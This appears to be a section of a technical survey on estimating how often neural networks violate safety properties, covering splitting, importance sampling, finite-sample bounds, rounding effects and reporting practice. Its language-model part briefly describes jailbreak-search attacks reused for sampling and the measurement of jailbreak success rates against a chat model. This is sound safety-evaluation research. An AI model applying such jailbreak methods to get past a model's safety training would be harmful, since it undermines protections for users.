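*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive splitting to trained networks. Its first test used a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Decision verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, returning SAT for 172 and UNSAT for 328.

With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per refill, splitting found a violation for all 172 SAT properties and returned zero for all 328 UNSAT ones. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violations for eight of the SAT properties. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to give a good estimate, the two methods agreed closely. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain sampling run about 3 minutes, though plain sampling would need far fewer draws, and so less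 time, where violations are common.

They also tested image classifiers, the largest with about 2 million parameters. A violation was a small change to an image that changed the label the classifier gave it. The estimates again matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible. The number of Markov chain moves mattered more for rarer violations and for images with more pixels, since a chain takes longer to explore a larger space.

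In another experiment, Webb and colleagues used splitting to track a digit classifier's violation rate during training with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which makes a network resist small changes to its inputs. The training covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lowered the violation rate for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 the rate began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. The smallest rate they distinguished from zero was e^−250, or about 10^−109. Plain sampling can't check estimates near that size. Even in the ideal case, splitting with 10,000 particles would give a relative error of about 31% after 109 stages.

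Wong and Kolter's method can also certify that an image has no violations within a given distance, so Webb and colleagues compared its certificates with their own estimates on 50 images. The share of certified images is a lower bound on the share without violations, because the method's loose output bounds leave some safe images uncertified. The share with an estimate of zero is an upper bound, because splitting always gives an estimate of zero for an image without violations. Certification ran out of memory for the two larger distances and for the early stages of training, but splitting gave results throughout.

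### Testing a tiny threshold

A variant of splitting discards only the lowest-scoring particle at each step and replaces it with a moved copy of another. It is well suited to testing whether the rate is below a threshold. Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset used splitting for such tests in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021).

With N particles, each discard shrinks the remaining probability by a factor of about 1 − 1/N. In the ideal case, the number of discards before every particle is a violation follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p), where p is the violation rate. With 100 particles and a rate of 10^−9, the mean is 2,072. If the rate is 10^−9 or more, this number has at most about a 1% chance of exceeding 2,180. A tester who still has a non-violating particle after 2,180 discards can therefore claim with about 99% confidence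 that the rate is below 10^−9. At 1,000 moves per replacement, this takes about 2.2 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would need 4.6 billion samples without a violation. The 99% figure holds only if every replacement is an independent draw from above the current level, which a finite Markov chain doesn't guarantee.

### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution under which violations are common, then gives each violation a weight that corrects for this. Let π be the density of the real input distribution, q the density of the proposal, and V(x) a function that is 1 for violations and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is

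p = ∫ V(x)·π(x) dx = ∫ V(x)·(π(x)/q(x))·q(x) dx.

The last integral is an average over draws from q. The estimate from n such draws is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ V(x_i)·π(x_i)/q(x_i).

Its average is exactly p as long as q is positive at every violating input that has positive density under π. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, also give the best possible proposal, q(x) = V(x)·π(x)/p. Every draw from it is a violation with weight p, so a single draw gives the answer. But using the formula requires already knowing p, so practical methods look for an approximation to this proposal.

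A small example shows the method's strength and its main danger. The network N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 5 has one input, x, which follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The network violates its property when N(x) > 0, which happens when x is above 5 or below −5, so the violation rate is 5.7 × 10^−7.

Suppose a tester knows only about the violations above 5 and draws from a Gaussian centred at 5. About half of the draws are violations, each with weight e^(12.5 − 5x). With 10,000 draws, the estimate will be close to 2.9 × 10^−7, with a measured standard error of 2.4%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2.7 × 10^−7 to 3.0 × 10^−7, but the true rate is twice as high.

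The formula is still correct on average, because a draw below −5 would have a weight of at least 2 × 10^16, more than enough to offset the earlier underestimates. But such a draw occurs about once in 10^23 attempts. These rare draws make the true variance enormous, but the measured variance looks small because the sample contains none of them.

Methods that adjust the proposal automatically can fail in the same way. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes an earlier method that repeatedly moves a single proposal towards its best sample, so the proposal can settle on one failure region and undersample the rest. The paper's own method adapts several proposals at once to keep the samples diverse.

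### Guarantees for a finite sample

The interval in the example is asymptotic, so its confidence level is correct only in the limit of many draws, and the sample does not show whether n is large enough. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that is valid for any sample size. They use it to bound how often a control system that starts in a supposedly safe set later violates its specification.

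Their proposal is a mixture. With probability α it draws from a region that seems prone to failure, and with probability 1 − α from the real distribution. Its density is never below (1 − α)·π(x), so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Let Z be the average of the weighted results and v their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ Z + √(2·v·ln(2/β)/n) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

The proof divides the weighted results by W so that they lie between 0 and 1, then applies a known inequality for such variables. The bound holds even if the suspected failure region is wrong or incomplete, as long as the tester chooses the region before drawing these samples.

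The last term makes the bound safe, but also weak at very low rates. In the Gaussian example, 10,000 draws with α = 0.5 and β = 0.01 can't give a bound below 0.25%, which is over 4,000 times the true rate. To certify a rate of 10^−9 at the same settings, the last term alone requires about 25 billion draws, while plain sampling would need 4.6 billion samples with no violations.

A tester who assumes nothing about the network needs many runs to find rare violations reliably. Suppose the inputs are divided into a billion sets of equal probability, and the network violates its property on only one of them, chosen at random, with no sign of it in the outputs elsewhere. A million runs, on whatever inputs the tester chooses, have at most a one in a thousand chance of finding that set. Splitting and importance sampling need fewer runs because they assume that the scores or the proposal distribution,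 respectively, will lead the tester to all the important violations.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on two systems with failure rates near 1%, where the last term is small. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million samples gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The gain is modest, and these tests don't show how the bound performs on rare events.

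### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. These models read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token gets the highest logit when the input is random. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words. The tokens within each input were independent.

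The target tokens had rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. To estimate the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. The rarest rates are still uncertain, because a token with a rate of 10^−9 appears only about four times in that many inputs.

They compared two kinds of importance sampling with two kinds of activation extrapolation:

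- Token-gradient sampling makes certain tokens more likely at each position, namely those that raise the target's logit according to the model's gradients. It still draws each position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings sampling changes one token at a time and can find combinations that work together. Its moves come from an attack that searches for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
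- Quadratic logit decomposition runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each final activation vector into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² synthetic vectors, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.
- Gaussian logit difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Their measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

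| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, with the version that handles combinations of tokens doing best on the larger two. Even the lowest losses, though, were about as high as the loss from estimates that are ten times too high for every token.

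Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the rare output. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability. The quadratic method's weakness is its assumption that the two parts of the activation are independent. With many more samples, its results improved, then levelled off, still worse than those of importance sampling.

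The scores also depended on information that a real user wouldn't have. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed every method's estimates through a correction curve fitted to the known rates of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu criticize this step in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the correction, both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens on the same benchmark.

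Parulekar and Liu also apply splitting to this problem. Their particles are final activation vectors instead of texts, and the score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The Markov chain follows the gradient of a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which keeps the particles realistic. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the quadratic method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the quadratic method had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate.

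The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations. For hexadecimal strings, the tails didn't match, and some estimates were far too low. A particle can also reach the target even if no text produces its activation vector.

These experiments all concern a single output token, whereas most failures that matter involve a longer response. Parulekar and Liu describe related work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations to make harmful responses common, then reweight the results to estimate the rate for the original model.

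### Learning the score from examples

No formula gives a score for a failure such as "the response is harmful", so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from labelled examples. An encoder turns failures and normal cases into vectors, and the score measures how close a new vector is to those of the failures. Splitting then uses this score as usual.

They first tested this on randomly changed images of handwritten digits, which were misclassified about 0.4% of the time on average. The learned scores gave errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those of an existing splitting method. But Wang and colleagues trace the existing method's errors to a badly set threshold that made it overestimate the rate by a factor of 2.4, so the comparison isn't a fair test of hand-written scores. The failures were also common enough that about 25,000 plain samples would estimate their rate with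 a relative standard error of 10%.

The second test concerned jailbreaks of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model wrote the attacks and a third judged whether the responses were unsafe. Wang and colleagues imagined a population in which a fraction η of users are attackers, and estimated the jailbreak rate over all users. Across five turns of the attack conversations and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates themselves were uncertain by about 28%, so this agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

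The rarity here comes almost entirely from η. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the reference rate is that share multiplied by η. A few thousand plain samples of attacks would therefore be enough to estimate the rate. The method also needs a correction factor computed from labelled jailbreaks. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack and kept the old factor, the error rose to about 42%. Recomputing the factor reduced the error to 2.9%. For a truly rare failure, however, a tester may have no labelled examples from which to compute the factor.

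SCARCE's guarantee holds whenever the user stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true probability of the event that the splitting stages target. For δ = 0.05, the estimate stays within 20 times the true probability with at least 95% probability. This assumes that the share recorded at each stage is not too high on average. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are the more serious error for safety.

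### Estimates of zero, and what a verifier adds

If a network has no violations, the level in splitting never reaches 0, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the product of the recorded shares falls below a chosen minimum, and return zero. A result of zero means only that no particle reached a violation before the estimate fell below that minimum. Violations may still exist in a region the particles missed, or they may be rarer than the minimum.

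Splitting also returns zero for the network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2, whose only violation on the unit square is the corner (1, 1). The score is above −e on an area of e²/2, so each stage that keeps a tenth of the remaining area brings the level about 3.2 times closer to 0 without ever reaching it. A zero estimate therefore doesn't rule out violations, but a non-zero estimate from splitting on inputs comes with violating inputs that anyone can check by running the network.

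Even when a verifier can't solve the whole problem, it can prove that a region contains no violations, which rules out any that sampling might have missed there. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes using a verification technique to find a set that encloses all the violations, then using importance sampling to estimate how much of that set violates the property.

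The running example with the threshold of 0.999 shows how much this can help. N is never more than ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so a violation requires x1 + x2 > 1.999. Since neither input can exceed 1, both must be above 0.999. All violations therefore lie in a square of area 10^−6, and they fill 3/8 of it. With 10,000 samples from this square, the estimated violation rate has a relative standard error of 1.3%. Sampling from the whole region would take about 16 billion samples to reach the same precision.

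Every draw in the small square has the same weight, 10^−6, so the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for any number of samples. If 10,000 draws there had found no violations, the tester could have claimed a rate below 3 × 10^−10 with 95% confidence. The gain over plain sampling depends on how tightly the verifier can enclose the violations. For a large image classifier, the enclosing set may be almost the whole region, and then there is no gain.

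## Choosing a method and checking a reported rate

The right method depends on the kind of network, how many inputs vary, how rare violations are and what guarantee the user needs. Two quick tests narrow the choice. The first is to run a decision verifier, because an UNSAT verdict means the count is zero. Marzari and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on property 2 for five ACAS Xu networks. It found a violation in about 8 seconds for three of them, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that the other two have none.

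If violations exist, the second test is a pilot run of 10,000 random inputs. With no violations among them, the rate is probably below 0.03%. If the inputs are discrete and there are at most a few billion of them, running the network on every one gives the exact rate without any special tool. Otherwise the options are:

| Network and inputs | Expected rate | Guarantee | Method | Largest case shown |
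|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network that can be run | above one in a million | probable bounds | random sampling | image classifier with about 50 million hidden units |
| Binarized, small region | any | exact | decision diagrams | 784 input bits, 200 hidden units |
| Binarized, about 100 input bits | any | probable bounds, relative error | random hashing | 51,410 parameters, with many timeouts |
| 8-bit fixed-point | very low | exact | VerQ2 | 70 hidden units, 11 varying inputs, with some timeouts |
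| ReLU, about 3 inputs | any | exact | adding up volumes | 96 hidden units, in small regions |
| ReLU, about 5 inputs | above 0.1% | certain bounds | PV | 300 hidden units |
| ReLU, where a list of regions is needed | any | probable, for each region | ε-ProVe | 22 inputs, 128 hidden units |
| ReLU, many inputs | below one in a million | none for a finite sample | multilevel splitting | image classifier with about 2 million parameters |

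Certain bounds are rarely available when hundreds of inputs vary, as PV's results on images showed.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after each operation, so its output can depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a network with one input x between 0 and 1 computes 2^24 + x − 2^24 from left to right, and violates its property when the output is above 0. With real numbers, the output is x and the violation rate is 100%. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + x rounds to 2^24, the output is always 0, and the violation rate is 0%. If the program subtracts 2^24 before it adds x, the output is x again and the violations return.

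Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like this one to prove that a verifier's bounds can be correct for the real-number network but wrong for the deployed one. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network still performs a different calculation. Parallel hardware can also change the order of addition between runs, so the same input may violate the property on one run and not on the next. Every verifier they tested failed on networks they designed to behave differently in a particular deployment environment.

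Rounding can also create violations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that assumes real numbers would correctly find no violations of the property "a larger input never gives a smaller output", but the deployed function violates it.

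Verifying the program code itself would take rounding into account, but the available tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 test programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

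In most trained networks, rounding errors are small and matter only for inputs whose output is close to the threshold. If the deployed output never differs from the real-number output by more than e, the deployed violation rate lies between the rates for "N is above e" and "N is above −e". A counting tool can compute both. For the running example with e = 10^−6, these rates are about 3/8 and 5/8, because N is exactly 0 on a quarter of the square. If few outputs are near the threshold, the two rates are almost equal.

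The counting tool also makes rounding errors. PV, for example, adds up the probabilities of many boxes without accounting for rounding. With a million boxes, the worst-case error is about 10^−10 in 64-bit arithmetic, which is negligible at a rate of 1%. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default in PyTorch, on which PV is built, the worst-case error is about six percentage points. Actual errors are normally much smaller, but a reviewer should ask which format the tool used. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up would keep the sums valid.

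A reviewer can test for many of these problems at once by running the deployed network on random inputs and checking whether the share of violations is consistent with the reported bounds.

### The inputs the network will receive

To see how far a rate by volume can be from the rate in use, suppose a tool reports that violations fill 0.5% of the region's volume, but 30% of real inputs fall in a busy area that makes up only 1% of it. Assume that real inputs are evenly spread within the busy area and within the rest of the region. The rate in use then depends on where the violations are:

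| Location of the violations | Rate by volume | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| All in the busy area | 0.5% | 15% |
| Evenly spread over the region | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All outside the busy area | 0.5% | 0.35% |

In the first case, the violations fill half of the busy area, so half of the 30% of inputs that fall there are violations.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. A second network might violate its property on 5% of the volume, all of it outside the busy area. That is ten times the violating volume of the network in the first row, but the second network fails on only 3.5% of real inputs, less than a quarter of the first network's rate.

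One remedy is to count each area separately. If the rates are p1 in the busy area and p2 elsewhere, the rate in use is 0.3·p1 + 0.7·p2. If traffic changes, engineers can update the weights without counting again. PV can also use the combined distribution directly, since it accepts mixtures of simpler distributions. If the busy area is a polytope instead of a box, PV bounds the probability that an input is in the polytope and violates the property, then divides by the probability that an input is in the polytope.

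The 30% is itself an estimate, so a reviewer should ask what data it comes from. If the true share could be between 20% and 40%, the rate in the first row could be between 10% and 20%.

### When someone is searching for violations

An attacker can often find even rare violations quickly by repeatedly changing the input so that the network's output moves toward a violation. If the running example violates its property only when N is above 0.999, the violation rate is about one in 2.7 million. But an attacker who starts at (0.5, 0.9) and keeps increasing both inputs soon reaches the corner (1, 1), where N is 1, and can then reuse that input.

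Such searches also work on trained networks. In Webb and colleagues' collision-prediction tests, multilevel splitting found violations that sampling 10 billion random inputs had missed.

Protection against an attacker requires a proof that no input the attacker can reach violates the property. The proof also has to apply to the deployed network. Szász and colleagues cite work showing that changing the order of a network's additions can be enough to produce misclassified inputs.

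### What the confidence covers

A stated confidence may apply to one end of an interval, the whole interval or a whole table of results. CountingProVe's proof supports 98.4% confidence for each interval, and Marzari and colleagues report 34 intervals for property 2, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 53%. The actual risk is probably much lower, because the proof relies on a crude inequality. Raising the confidence for the whole table to 99% would take 637 runs per bound instead of 350.

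ε-ProVe's 99.9% is meant to cover all the boxes from one run, but not runs on several networks. Over 36 networks, the allowed error adds up to 3.6%. A reviewer should also count any tests that the report leaves out, because a developer who tries many properties and publishes only the best results has used up more of the error allowance than the report shows. Certain bounds need no such correction.

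Comparing networks requires intervals that do not overlap. The 34 CountingProVe intervals took about 137 hours in total to compute, but all of them contain 2.4%, so they do not establish that any network has a lower violation rate than any other. Lower bounds above zero do show that 32 of the networks have violations, but a decision verifier can establish this in much less time.

### Do the ACAS Xu results agree?

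Five methods have produced figures for property 2 on the same three networks:

| Network | ProVe_SLR, exact | PV, one hour | CountingProVe | ε-ProVe | A million random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.30–3.61% | at most 3.61% | 1.44% |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.10–2.61% | at most 0.73% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 1.97–2.57% | 1.96–4.65% | at most 4.52% | 2.26% |

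All the bounds are consistent with the exact rates. Only the exact and sampled rates for N5,8 disagree. They differ by 0.06 percentage points, and the standard error of the sampled rate is about 0.015 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The grid used for the exact count may explain the gap. Property 2 restricts the aircraft's own speed to a twentieth of its full range. If a tool scales each full range to a width of 1 and uses steps of 0.001, only about 50 steps cover the permitted speeds. Moving a border by half a step then shifts it by 1% of the permitted range, and similar shifts along other inputs could add up to the gap. Both rates lie within PV's guaranteed bounds, so PV's result does not determine which is closer to the true volume.

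CountingProVe's results also depend on the grid. With inputs rounded to one decimal digit, its intervals for property 2 were 64.8 percentage points wide on average. With three digits they were 2.83 points wide, and with five digits 2.2, but the average time rose from about 242 to 315 minutes. The table above uses three digits.

Raw counts are easier to get wrong than rates. For N2,7, Marzari and colleagues convert a lower bound of 2.35% into "at least 23547 violation points" on a three-digit grid. That is 2.35% of 1,001², the number of grid points for a network with two inputs, but N2,7 has five. With 1,001 values for each input, the lower bound would be about 24 trillion points.

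Settings can also change the result of a single tool. In Marzari and colleagues' study of safe regions, ε-ProVe left 0.38% of the region for N4,9 outside its safe boxes, but Boetius and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 0.73% when they ran the tool. Up to 0.5% of the volume in the safe boxes may be violations, so the 0.38% is not a guaranteed upper bound. Including this allowance raises it to 0.88%.

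The yes-or-no verdicts agree less well. CountingProVe's 34 results are supposed to cover only networks that violate property 2, but they include N3,3, for which α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT. ε-ProVe also labelled N3,3's whole region safe, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed this with another verifier, VeriNet. CountingProVe's interval of 0% to 2.54% for N3,3 is still correct because it includes zero.

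The α,β-CROWN results also conflict with the original 2017 results. Katz and colleagues found only one UNSAT among the 36 networks they checked, but α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT for two of them, N3,3 and N4,2. At least one verdict is wrong unless the two studies used slightly different versions of the property or the networks. Rounding inside a verifier could cause such an error.

### What a report must state

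For others to reproduce a violation rate, the report should include:

- the network file, the number format in which the network runs, and the software and hardware that run it;
- the input region in its original units, and how the program scales the inputs;
- the exact condition for a violation, including whether an output on the threshold counts;
- the measure: the grid step, volume, or an input distribution along with the data behind it;
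- the tool's version and settings, the random seed, the time limit and the computer used;
- how the tool handles rounding, both in the network and in its own sums;
- whether the bounds are certain or probable, and whether the stated confidence covers both ends and all the results;
- every property and network tested, including runs that did not finish;
- for sampling, the number of inputs drawn, the number of violations, and the rule for when to stop;
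- some of the violating inputs, if the method finds them, with the deployed network's output for each.
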